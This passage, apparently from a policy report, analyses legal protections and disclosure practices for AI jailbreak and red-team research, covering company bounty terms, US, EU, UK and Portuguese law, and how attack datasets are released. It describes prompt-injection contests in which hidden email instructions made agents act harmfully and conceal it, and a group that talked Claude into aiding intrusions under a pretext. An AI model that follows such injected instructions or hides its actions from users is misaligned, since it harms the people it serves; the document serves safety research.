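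The companies' public security programmes are less restrictive, but they still give the company some control over timing. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the date. However, its policy bars researchers from revealing even that a flaw exists until they have written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. OpenAI aims to give its approval within 90 days. Under the 2024 proposal, the duty of confidentiality would instead normally end when the agreed period expired, even if the company had not replied.

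Researchers can accept these restrictions just by submitting a report. Under HackerOne's terms for researchers, anyone who makes a submission available to a customer agrees to that customer's policy, which overrides HackerOne's own disclosure guidelines. Someone who finds a jailbreak independently should therefore read the programme's terms before submitting it for a reward.

### Who decides what counts as good faith?

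Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, and Meta used the same words in 2024. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company gives up this power. A company that keeps it could withdraw protection from the researchers whose findings embarrass it most.

Companies have reasons to want the power. They hold the activity logs, and they may need to act quickly against someone who claims to be a researcher while demanding money. Anthropic limits its discretion by saying it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its guidelines. In many US states, a court would expect a company to use such a contractual power honestly. But a researcher would have to go to court to make that argument, and a safe harbour is mainly meant to keep researchers out of court.

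Under HackerOne's alternative, the company and the researcher try to agree, and look to best practices and standards if they cannot. This is fairer, but it doesn't specify who settles the dispute. Best practice is also much less established for jailbreak research than for software flaws, particularly on whether to publish prompts. An independent reviewer could settle such disputes, as in the proposed appeals process for suspended accounts. None of the five companies in the table has announced such a reviewer for legal disputes with testers.

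A company can also change its policy while a study is under way. Under Anthropic's bounty rules, vulnerabilities disclosed before a change remain subject to the earlier version. This would not clearly protect a researcher who had finished testing but not yet reported the flaw. HackerOne's standard would cover the work from the time of the test.

### Would a safe harbour protect attackers?

An attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. Someone who stole API keys, sold harmful outputs or published without notice would have broken the conditions and could still face a lawsuit.

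A legal promise not to sue honest testers does little to weaken a company's defences, since it can still sue everyone else. A technical promise not to close their accounts is riskier, because closing an account is one of the fastest ways to stop an attack in progress. If someone posing as a researcher gets accurate weapon instructions before anyone reviews the account, a later finding of bad faith will not undo the disclosure.

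Registration in advance reduces the risk of misuse, because an attacker would have to give a name and an institution that the company could contact. Under the proposal, a company that still had concerns could suspend an account that had passed every check, and then contact the institution. That makes the scheme safer but leaves honest researchers with less certainty. The authors believe the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse. They acknowledge that others may disagree, and they call for more empirical study of the trade-off.

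### Prosecutors and third parties

A company can promise not to bring its own legal claims against researchers, but that promise does not bind prosecutors. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours for testing whether models produce illegal content.

A promise can still affect a criminal case indirectly, because a company's published authorisation would be strong evidence against a charge under the CFAA or Section 1201. A promise not to sue, without authorisation, would help less.

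Testing AI agents can create problems with other companies, because an agent may send email, buy goods or search someone else's database during a test. OpenAI's safety bounty covers flaws in agents that connect to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections, but it requires testers to obey the terms of any third party involved. OpenAI's permission to attack its agent therefore does not extend to an online shop that the agent visits.

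The bug bounty run by GitHub, which hosts software code, gives researchers some protection from legal action by third parties. Before GitHub shares the substance of a report with an affected third party, it tells the researcher and gets the third party's commitment not to take legal action against them. It reveals the researcher's identity only with their written permission. An AI company could do the same when a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model.

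### A model on another company's servers

Suppose a university researcher rents access to a model through a cloud company that did not develop it. The cloud company runs the model on its own servers, bills the researcher and adds its own filter. The developer has adopted both 2024 commitments in full, but the cloud company has adopted neither. The researcher sends 400 jailbreak prompts, and the cloud company suspends the account.

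The developer's promise not to sue still applies when researchers use its model through a cloud company. But the developer can waive only its own terms, so the cloud company can still enforce its rules. The developer's authorisation under the CFAA is also less useful, because the developer does not own the servers. If the cloud company suspended a researcher's account, the developer could confirm that the research was in good faith, but it could not reopen the account. The suspension might also stop other work, since a university laboratory may keep its data and software with the same cloud company.

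Existing policies leave the same gap. Anthropic excludes third-party systems from its disclosure policy and tells researchers to follow the third parties' own rules. HackerOne's framework covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation "owned or controlled". A developer might control the model while a cloud company controls the servers, and it is not obvious which of them would count as owning or controlling the system.

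If a jailbreak defeats the model's training, the developer needs to know, but if it defeats only the added filter, the cloud company does. The researcher may be unable to tell which happened, so it is sensible to report to both companies, though this could mean accepting two sets of confidentiality terms and waiting for the later of their publication dates.

The safest course is to get written permission from both companies before testing. The researcher could instead use the developer's own service, where the developer's promises apply in full. But this would not show how the model behaves behind the cloud company's filter, which is how that company's customers use it.

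## What protection have governments given?

Governments have protected some testing of AI models, but mostly through computer security rules, or only for testers whom a company or minister has approved. The US Justice Department tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. AI companies that signed an EU code agreed not to retaliate against independent evaluators. A UK law lets ministers authorise tests for child abuse imagery. Portugal has exempted people who look for security flaws from parts of its cybercrime law. Only the EU code expressly protects publishing as well as testing.

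| Measure | Legal force | Protects testing? | Protects publishing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy, 2022 | Instruction to federal prosecutors, which the department can withdraw | Yes for security flaws, partly for other AI testing | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Voluntary commitment by companies | Yes, for independent external evaluators | Yes, usually within 30 business days |
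| UK Crime and Policing Act, 2026 | Statute, but the defence needs further regulations | Not yet; later, for authorised testers | No |
| Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 | Statute, in force since April 2026 | Yes, for security vulnerabilities | Not clearly |
| Ten US state AI bills | Four are law | No | No |

### The US Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department replaced its 2014 policy on CFAA charges and for the first time directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Its definition covers people who access a computer solely to find or fix a security flaw, take care to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. The word "solely" could exclude people with other motives. *The New York Times*, for example, could not have relied on this definition because it tested ChatGPT to find evidence for a copyright claim.

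The policy also lists minor violations that do not justify a federal charge by themselves, such as embellishing a dating profile, using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them and breaking an access restriction in terms of service. The department wants prosecutors to concentrate on people who had no authorisation at all, or who knowingly entered a part of a computer that was off limits to them, such as someone with one email account who reads other users' emails.

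Before bringing any CFAA charge, a federal prosecutor must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section. If that section advises against the charge, the prosecutor must inform the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-highest official, and sometimes needs that official's approval. This makes it harder for one local office to bring an unusual case against a researcher.

These checks operate only inside the department. The policy did not change the statute that Congress passed, which judges still apply. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (2022) reported that legal experts still advised caution, because researchers cannot use the guidelines as a defence in court. A company can still sue under the CFAA. State prosecutors can use state computer crime laws, and federal prosecutors can use other statutes, such as the wire fraud statute.

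The department could also withdraw the policy. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring a federal charge, so a later administration could charge someone for a test they ran while the policy was in force. The department's website now labels the 2022 announcement as archived and possibly outdated, though that does not necessarily mean the policy has ended.

It is unclear how much practical effect the policy has had. Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, said the Justice Department had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith security research, and JD Supra questioned whether prosecutors would approach cases differently. The policy may be most useful before a study starts, when a university's lawyers are deciding whether to approve it.

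### AI safety testing under the same policy

Stanford HAI noted in 2025 that security research had safeguards from the Justice Department, while research on AI safety and trustworthiness had nothing comparable. The safeguards cover testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", a phrase that is hard to apply to some AI research. Tricking an AI agent into forwarding someone's email to a stranger exploits a security flaw in the ordinary sense, but testing whether a recruitment model ranks women below men does not. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent is harder to classify. The tester could argue that the flaw is in the filter, which the company installed for protection, but the definition leaves this unclear.

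The list of minor violations helps safety testers more, because it applies regardless of the test's purpose. One item on the list is creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, a common way to look for discrimination. Sending invented CVs to a recruitment model is similar. A term that forbids jailbreaking is also a weaker basis for a charge than an access restriction, because it limits how customers use a model they are already allowed to access.

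A tester who defeats a filter has less legal protection. According to JD Supra, the department's comments on the policy emphasised technical barriers as well as contractual limits in deciding when someone exceeds authorised access. A prosecutor could argue that the filter is a technical barrier and that the tester therefore did more than break a written rule.

The policy concerns charges for accessing a computer. It does not protect publishing, so it would not help someone accused of distributing weapon instructions or exporting controlled technology.

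### The EU promise not to retaliate

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said it was unclear what this meant in practice. Independent experts drafted a code to explain the requirement, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

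The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. Evaluators also get the versions with the fewest safeguards and the models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), both of which ordinary customers rarely see. A company does not have to give this access for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable one that already meets the Code's standards.

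The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. It must not train its models on their prompts or outputs without permission, which protects the tests as well as the evaluators.

Signatories also agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings. The promise therefore covers suspended accounts as well as lawsuits. It applies as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

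- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
- They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not spread it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public.
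- They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or other businesses involved. Disclosure on an agreed timetable does not count as a threat.
- They follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure must normally stop the company from delaying publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If an evaluator reported a jailbreak on 1 February 2027, the company could delay publication until 15 March, assuming no public holidays. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 allowed about twice as long. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, but under its general rules for researchers OpenAI aims to make a decision within 90 days, and Anthropic's general rules set no deadline. The companies may have separate procedures for evaluators they select under the Code.

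The clause allows a longer delay when it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would probably qualify. The clause sets no maximum for these delays and does not specify who decides whether one is justified, so evaluators are least certain about when they can publish their most serious findings.

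The clause may not protect uninvited testers. It refers to "the independent external evaluators", and the surrounding text is about people the company has selected and given access. A student who jailbreaks the public chatbot could argue that they are also independent and external, but the company would have the stronger argument. Because this part of the Code deals with systemic risk, it would probably not cover a study of whether a chatbot gives worse financial advice to people with foreign names.

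### Signatories and enforcement in 2026

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promise to evaluators. That promise adds to what xAI already offered, because its own security page makes no legal promise to researchers. Meta refused to sign.

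The Code is voluntary and not legally binding, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. An evaluator would therefore find it hard to sue a signatory that broke its promise by suspending their account. The Commission could act only through the AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, it gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

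Companies benefit from following the Code because it makes compliance with the Act easier to show. CSET calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The law firm's account is closer to the Act, which reserves the formal presumption for developers that follow official European technical standards.

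A signatory that punished an evaluator would thus weaken its own evidence of compliance. The AI Office, which supervises these developers for the Commission, could ask how else the company had checked its model after release. The Commission is much less likely to impose a large fine over one suspended account. Meta must satisfy the same law by other means, but it has made no such promise to evaluators.

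### The UK scheme for authorised testers

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to give testers a defence to serious criminal charges, but the defence does not exist until they make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, as the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) reported, and the sections on testing came into force on 29 June. By early December 2026 there was no sign that ministers had made any regulations.

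Making or holding sexual images of children is a crime in the UK, even for a company checking its own product. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote that companies were legally blocked from such testing or faced significant legal risk. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked.

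The original proposal covered only tests for child sexual abuse material. In November 2025 the government extended it to extreme pornography and to intimate images made or shared without consent. It also added tests for advice on how to groom children, so the scheme can cover a chatbot's text as well as pictures.

Only people the minister has authorised will be able to use the defence. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that these would include technology companies and child safety charities. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) refers to organisations with "a legitimate need" and adds that the minister could authorise government officials. The Act does not rule out universities or individual researchers. Authorised testers may have to pay fees and meet conditions that the minister can change, and the regulations could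 make breaking those conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on each authorisation.

The defence can apply only to listed offences involving obscene, abusive or intimate material. These include distributing indecent images of children, so the regulations could allow authorised testers to pass results to each other. The activity must be part of a test or connected with one, so the regulations could not sensibly cover releasing a public dataset. Offences under the Computer Misuse Act and terrorism law are not on the list. The scheme does not protect testers if a developer suspends their accounts, and it permits testing but does not require developers to do any.

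British authorisation will not be a defence in an American court, because US federal law has no similar exemption. Many leading models run on servers in the United States, so a test could create an illegal image there. An authorised British charity might therefore need to run the model on a computer in the UK, which is practical for an open-weight model but requires the developer's help for a hosted one.

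The same Act creates an offence that could affect people who publish prompts. It will be a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years, to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing", including electronic information, for creating sexual images of children. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise AI models for this purpose. But a file of prompts adapted to get past an image model's filter could also fit the definition. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The offence was not yet in force when the testing power took effect in June, and the testing defence could eventually cover it.

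### Portugal's exemption for security researchers

Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 added an exemption for security researchers to the country's cybercrime law and came into force on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) explains that the exemption covers the offences of unauthorised access and data interception when someone commits them solely to find vulnerabilities and improve security. Researchers do not need a minister's approval or a company's invitation. Portuguese courts must apply the exemption, unlike the US Justice Department's policy, which American courts do not have to follow.

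Portugal's law sets strict conditions for protecting security researchers. Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* notes that researchers must look for flaws they did not create and disclose them properly. They must also use proportionate methods and respect data protection law. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports that they must not act to obtain an economic advantage, while HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* says the ban covers "improper" financial gain. The difference matters to anyone who hopes for a bounty. The law allows normal professional pay, but unsolicited testing in the hope of a reward would be riskier.

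The exemption fits AI models only in part. Portugal adopted it when it implemented NIS2, an EU directive on network security, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a technology product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to users and other people. A tester could therefore argue that a jailbreak that gets a model to give poison instructions exploits a vulnerability, since an attacker could use it to hurt someone. The argument fails for a model that gives biased answers to ordinary questions, because no one is attacking the model.

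Someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account may not need the exemption, because it is doubtful that this is unauthorised access. The exemption would be more useful to a tester who gets an AI agent to open another customer's files.

Some of the law's other conditions are awkward for red-teaming. It forbids social engineering, which usually means tricking people into giving up information or access. Telling a chatbot a false story doesn't deceive a person, but a cautious tester might want a lawyer's opinion first. Researchers must also delete the data they obtained within ten days after the owner fixes the flaw. This requirement, like Anthropic's rule against keeping data, suits customer records better than a red-teamer's evidence.

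The exemption does not clearly protect publishing. Researchers must promptly report a flaw to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and keep the data confidential. The law does not guarantee that they can later publish their prompts. Belgium, which introduced its own protection in 2023, explicitly requires researchers to get the consent of its cybersecurity centre before publishing a flaw.

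### State AI bills in the United States

In August 2026, Disclose.io reviewed ten AI bills from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. Its review, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, found that none of the bills creates an offence for researchers or makes them liable, and none contains a safe harbour. This finding applies to people who use an advanced model to test other computer systems with permission. The review did not separately examine jailbreaking the model itself. California's law protects a developer's employees who report serious dangers, but not independent testers.

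The bills require large developers to publish safety plans and reduce catastrophic risks. In New York and Massachusetts, "large" means at least $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the bills set a threshold for harm, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than ordinary research causes.

Disclose.io is still concerned that developers will block more legitimate security work, though it presents this as an inference. It acknowledges that AI companies were already refusing requests for help with cyberattacks before the bills. The effect of the laws would be hard to separate from this existing caution.

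The wording of the bills could still affect whether they cover authorized testing. Michigan's bill and one of the Illinois bills refer to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model, without distinguishing an attacker from a tester who has permission. California's law and several others cover a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This excludes most work that a person directs, but it could include an AI agent that tests a system by itself, even with the owner's permission, if the harm were large enough.

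Connecticut's definition is better for researchers. It limits "cyberattack" to access that is unauthorised or exceeds the permission given, and that impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. This excludes tests done with permission, and ordinary jailbreaks that only produce text, since they cause no such impairment. But the definition only determines which risks a developer must plan for, so it does not stop the developer from treating a test as misuse and closing the researcher's account.

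### Proposals for a federal safe harbour

Congress has not enacted a safe harbour for people who test AI models. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) suggested adding one to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on researchers' access to social media companies' data. Section 9 of the bill would have protected research on social media platforms, but they thought it probably excluded AI services such as OpenAI's. Unlike the Justice Department's policy, a statutory safe harbour could bind courts and private companies.

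Their other proposal relied on government purchasing. Congress had already told the Defense Department to create a bug bounty for AI models being added to military systems, but only for security vulnerabilities. Klyman and colleagues wanted the bounty to also cover "unsafe model behaviors" and drafted a clause under which the department's contracts would, where appropriate, allow participation in it. A company that wanted the contract would then have to accept the testing. The proposal would not help someone testing a product the military did not buy.

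They reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government forced them to. If so, voluntary promises will leave gaps at the companies least willing to make them. The same proposal claims that safety testing adds no safety risk, because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. This claim is too strong, because a less skilled attacker could use a jailbreak that a researcher published, even if a capable foreign government may not need it.

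Bills in Congress expire when a two-year session ends. The version of the platform bill that they discussed lapsed in January 2025. Any federal bill still pending in December 2026 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

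## How do researchers decide what to release, to whom and when?

What researchers release, and to whom, depends mainly on how much harm the material could do, whether anyone can fix the flaw and how many models share it. Those who test for dangerous misuse often publish their results and describe their methods in general terms, but share working attacks with only a few people. Researchers are more willing to release everything when the forbidden task was harmless, such as making a chatbot print a silly phrase.

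### From summary results to full release

A researcher has to choose how much detail to release and how many people may see it. The table lists the options from least to most open.

| What the researcher releases | What others can check | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Summary results, such as success rates | Whether the method was sound, but not whether the tester counted correctly | A hint about which models are weakest |
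| Categories of attack, with redacted examples | Whether the tester had a reasonable idea of what counts as a failure | A general idea of what works |
| Prompts without the model's outputs | Whether the attacks work on this model or another | Working attacks, until someone blocks them |
| Everything, but only to approved people | The whole study, though everyone else has to trust those people | Little, unless someone lies to get access or leaks the data |
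| Everything, to anyone | The whole study | The attacks and any dangerous answers, permanently |

Even summary results can be more or less detailed. Maple and colleagues gave each of their eight models an overall grade, but reported results by type of attack only for all eight together. Readers learn that role-play was among the most effective techniques, but not which model is weakest against it. The team expects never to publish more than these pooled results for weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It plans to publish more detail on child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts said organisations fighting the abuse could use results for individual models.

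Readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether the missing part would have changed their minds. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, states in its reports whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

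Leaving out a model's outputs keeps dangerous answers from the public but doesn't stop people from reusing the attacks that produced them. The MHJ jailbreak dataset omits the answers but includes labels for each tactic and the testers' comments on what they tried. According to the review in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, people could use the dataset to train tools that generate similar attacks.

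Access restrictions can be strict or little more than a formality. *AutoRed* (2025) describes a filtered dataset of attack prompts that anyone may use after agreeing to a responsible-use policy. The policy gives the publisher grounds for complaint if someone misuses the data, but a determined attacker could still agree to it and get access. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of attacks that unfold over several messages, keeps its successful prompts private and invites researchers to ask the author for them. For two of the test objectives, the author shares even a summary only with verified safety researchers. Anyone who wants to repeat the study therefore depends on the author to reply and approve the request.

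### How five datasets were released

Early red-teaming data was fairly open. In 2022 Anthropic published its full collection of attacks, including the model's answers, and said it hoped the release would help the field develop shared norms. The models were much less capable than today's, so their answers were less likely to help anyone do serious harm. In August 2023 more than 2,200 people tested models from eight developers at DEF CON, a hacker convention. The organisers waited until the following year to publish their findings, which gave the developers months to respond.

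Later competitions have made different choices. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which people wrote emails to hijack a simulated AI email assistant. The organisers published all 461,640 submissions under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the data for almost any purpose. They acknowledged that the data might help people develop stronger attacks on real systems.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues released much less with *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Their competition also concerned indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

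The team published only 95 of the successful attacks. All of them had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and failed on every closed model in the test. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the UK and US government AI institutes received everything. The team also published its testing software and offered to run its benchmark of 2,679 attacks on request, so someone with a new model can get a score without seeing the attacks. A developer who tested a model only against the 95 public attacks would probably get too favourable a result, because the team chose them for being weak.

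| Dataset | Size | Open to the public | Restricted or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team attacks, 2022 | 38,961 attacks | Conversations, including the model's answers | Little |
| MHJ, 2024 | 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations | Prompts, tactic labels and testers' comments | Model answers and export-controlled content removed |
| *LLMail-Inject*, 2025 | 461,640 submissions | All submissions, under the MIT licence | Nothing from the two contest phases |
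| Competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 2026 | 8,648 successful attacks | 95 attacks and the testing software | Company data goes to each company; two government institutes get everything |
| Benchmark by Maple and colleagues, 2026 | 264 hazardous requests, rewritten with 12 techniques | Grades, pooled results and scoring rules | Prompts, answers and code available to authorised auditors and researchers |

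Some of these differences come from what the researchers tested. An email that tricks a simulated assistant contains no recipe for a weapon, so its publisher has to consider only the risk of releasing the attack itself. Researchers who want to publish everything can choose a harmless target. In the 2023 HackAPrompt competition, for example, participants tried to make models print a boastful phrase. The printed phrase showed that an attack had worked and was useless to a criminal, although the same technique might still work on a more dangerous request.

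### The case for publishing more

A success rate can be misleading even if the tester is honest. Some tests count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is vague or useless. Maple and colleagues found that the AI models they used as judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Outsiders can find such errors only if they can read the answers.

Researchers also need the prompts to repeat a test, although the same prompts may not produce the same result. When Dziemian and colleagues sent successful attacks to the same models again, many failed. The attacks worked again at least half the time even on some of the strongest models, but a reader who saw only the first result might have assumed they always worked.

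Published attacks help people build defences. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) reused the HackAPrompt data to develop a filter. It replaced the contest's target phrase with random strings so that the filter could not simply learn to spot the phrase. *SoK* (2025) combined 445,752 public jailbreak prompts from 48 sources with more than a million harmless prompts. Developers need both kinds because a filter that blocks every jailbreak is of little use if it also blocks ordinary questions.

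*LLMail-Inject* argues that attack data can improve defences, noting that attacks succeeded less often in the contest's second phase than in its first. In the second phase, no attack got past all the defences combined when the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. But the organisers already had the data from the first phase, so the improvement is better evidence for collecting attacks than for publishing them.

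Publication can also push a company to act. In a 2010 study of software flaws, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given time. Those vendors knew how to write a patch, whereas an AI developer embarrassed by a published jailbreak may have no reliable way to fix it.

### The case for holding back

Publishing a technique does not ensure that developers will defend against it, even after several years. Maple and colleagues used only types of attack already described in published research and practitioners' reports, and these still raised the rate of unsafe answers in October 2026. The rate rose most in the three smallest models, by about 21 percentage points. Small models are also the easiest to run at home, beyond the developer's control.

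The number of models that share a flaw matters too. Dziemian and colleagues took successful attacks on each model and tried them on the others. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to fool, but the 44 benchmark attacks that fooled it succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the pattern is a reason for researchers to be most careful with attacks that succeed against the strongest model, since those may work on almost all models.

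One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A reader with one of them could have adapted it by changing a few words, so the paper describes the general idea behind these attacks and omits their text.

Withholding code is becoming less effective. *Paper2Skill* (2026) presents a system that turns published jailbreak papers into reusable tests, so a detailed description of a method may now give an attacker much of what the code would have.

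These arguments are weaker for material that is already easy to find. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares some jailbreaks with coercive control in abusive relationships, reproduces the text of a real jailbreak. The paper justifies this on the grounds that jailbreak communities already shared such texts freely and that its argument could not be made without quoting one. Many researchers could similarly ask whether a release would give an attacker anything that a few minutes of searching would not. Even a collection of public prompts can do so, because it saves an attacker the work of finding and sorting them.

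### How attackers use published jailbreaks

Some attackers copy public jailbreaks, although the known cases are unimpressive. Google's threat intelligence team reported in January 2025 that attackers had pasted slightly altered public jailbreak prompts into Gemini, hoping to get malicious code, but the attempts failed. In November 2025 Anthropic described a more capable group, which it linked to the Chinese state. The group got Claude to help with break-ins by claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. It invented this story itself and did not need a researcher's dataset.

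Other evidence suggests that public jailbreaks can work for a long time. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on forums, prompt-sharing sites and elsewhere online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, and OpenAI could have found it as easily as any attacker could.

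These reports have important gaps, because a company may miss jailbreaks that work and cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. None of this evidence compares misuse before and after a researcher published an attack. It gives little reason to withhold another version of a well-known trick. There is more reason to withhold a new universal jailbreak, because a capable group might use it effectively.

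### Why disclosure rules for software fit models badly

Coordinated disclosure suits a typical software bug because the vendor can reproduce the problem, fix the code and send customers a patch. Publishing the details then helps customers see why they should install it, and attackers can exploit the bug only against those who have not.

A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but either might block one wording and miss another. Delaying publication for 90 days is useful only if the developer can do something about the jailbreak in that time.

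People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Nobody wants a program to reveal a customer's password, but reasonable people differ on how a chatbot should discuss sex or religion. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that companies and researchers tend to focus on technical vulnerabilities, while most actual incidents involve unsafe content. Some companies dismiss reports about AI or have no way to receive them.

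Delaying disclosure of some problems harms the users whom the delay is meant to protect. If a chatbot encourages users to stop taking their medicine, they need to know at once. An attacker gains nothing from the news, so a waiting period would mainly protect the company's reputation.

*ADVERSA* tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the companies were not told before publication because the general techniques were already well known. That is a reasonable basis for not giving notice of the techniques. But the exact prompts were kept secret, so the companies could not see which ones had worked on their models unless they asked.

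### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has separate rules for problems that resemble software bugs and problems that do not. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), a "security vulnerability" has to be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- people widely agree that it is undesirable;
- malicious actors could use it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them meaningful uplift;
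- a specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer first about ordinary computer security flaws and a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the system is already public, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days, but it will agree to wait longer if the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. The 60-day period is longer than the 30 business days in the EU code and shorter than the 90 days common in software.

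"Behavioral flaws" include most of the other problems that Transluce studies, such as flattery, deception, hate speech and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before it publishes. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it in time, and whether secrecy would make the public safer. Under these rules it could immediately publish a finding that a chatbot flatters users who describe dangerous plans, since customers could switch to a safer product.

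The line between the two categories is not always clear. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but some have no specific fix, so they do not meet its third condition. Extremism generally counts as a behavioural flaw, although a propagandist could use a prompt that reliably produces recruitment material. Transluce can treat such a prompt more cautiously in its case-by-case review, but a developer cannot predict the result.

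The policy also has exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, particularly for open-weight models, and may tell a developer more than it tells the public. It may also keep some attack prompts secret so that it can later check whether the developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the published examples.

Transluce may also give no warning to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers, but it would expose a company's customers to the flaw while the company was still learning about it. Finally, Transluce may sign a non-disclosure agreement to get special access to a model, which would then override Transluce's own policy.

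### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce wrote its policy to comply with AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the Forum's eight founding members, including Transluce, SecureBio, RAND and METR, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need adequate access to the model, enough time and computing power, and control over their methods and how they present their results.

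Under Requirement 5.4, as Transluce describes it, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in their independent evaluations. A developer can then read the terms before testing starts, and outsiders can check afterwards whether the evaluator kept to them. A published policy also helps the evaluator resist a company that asks for more delay after seeing an embarrassing result.

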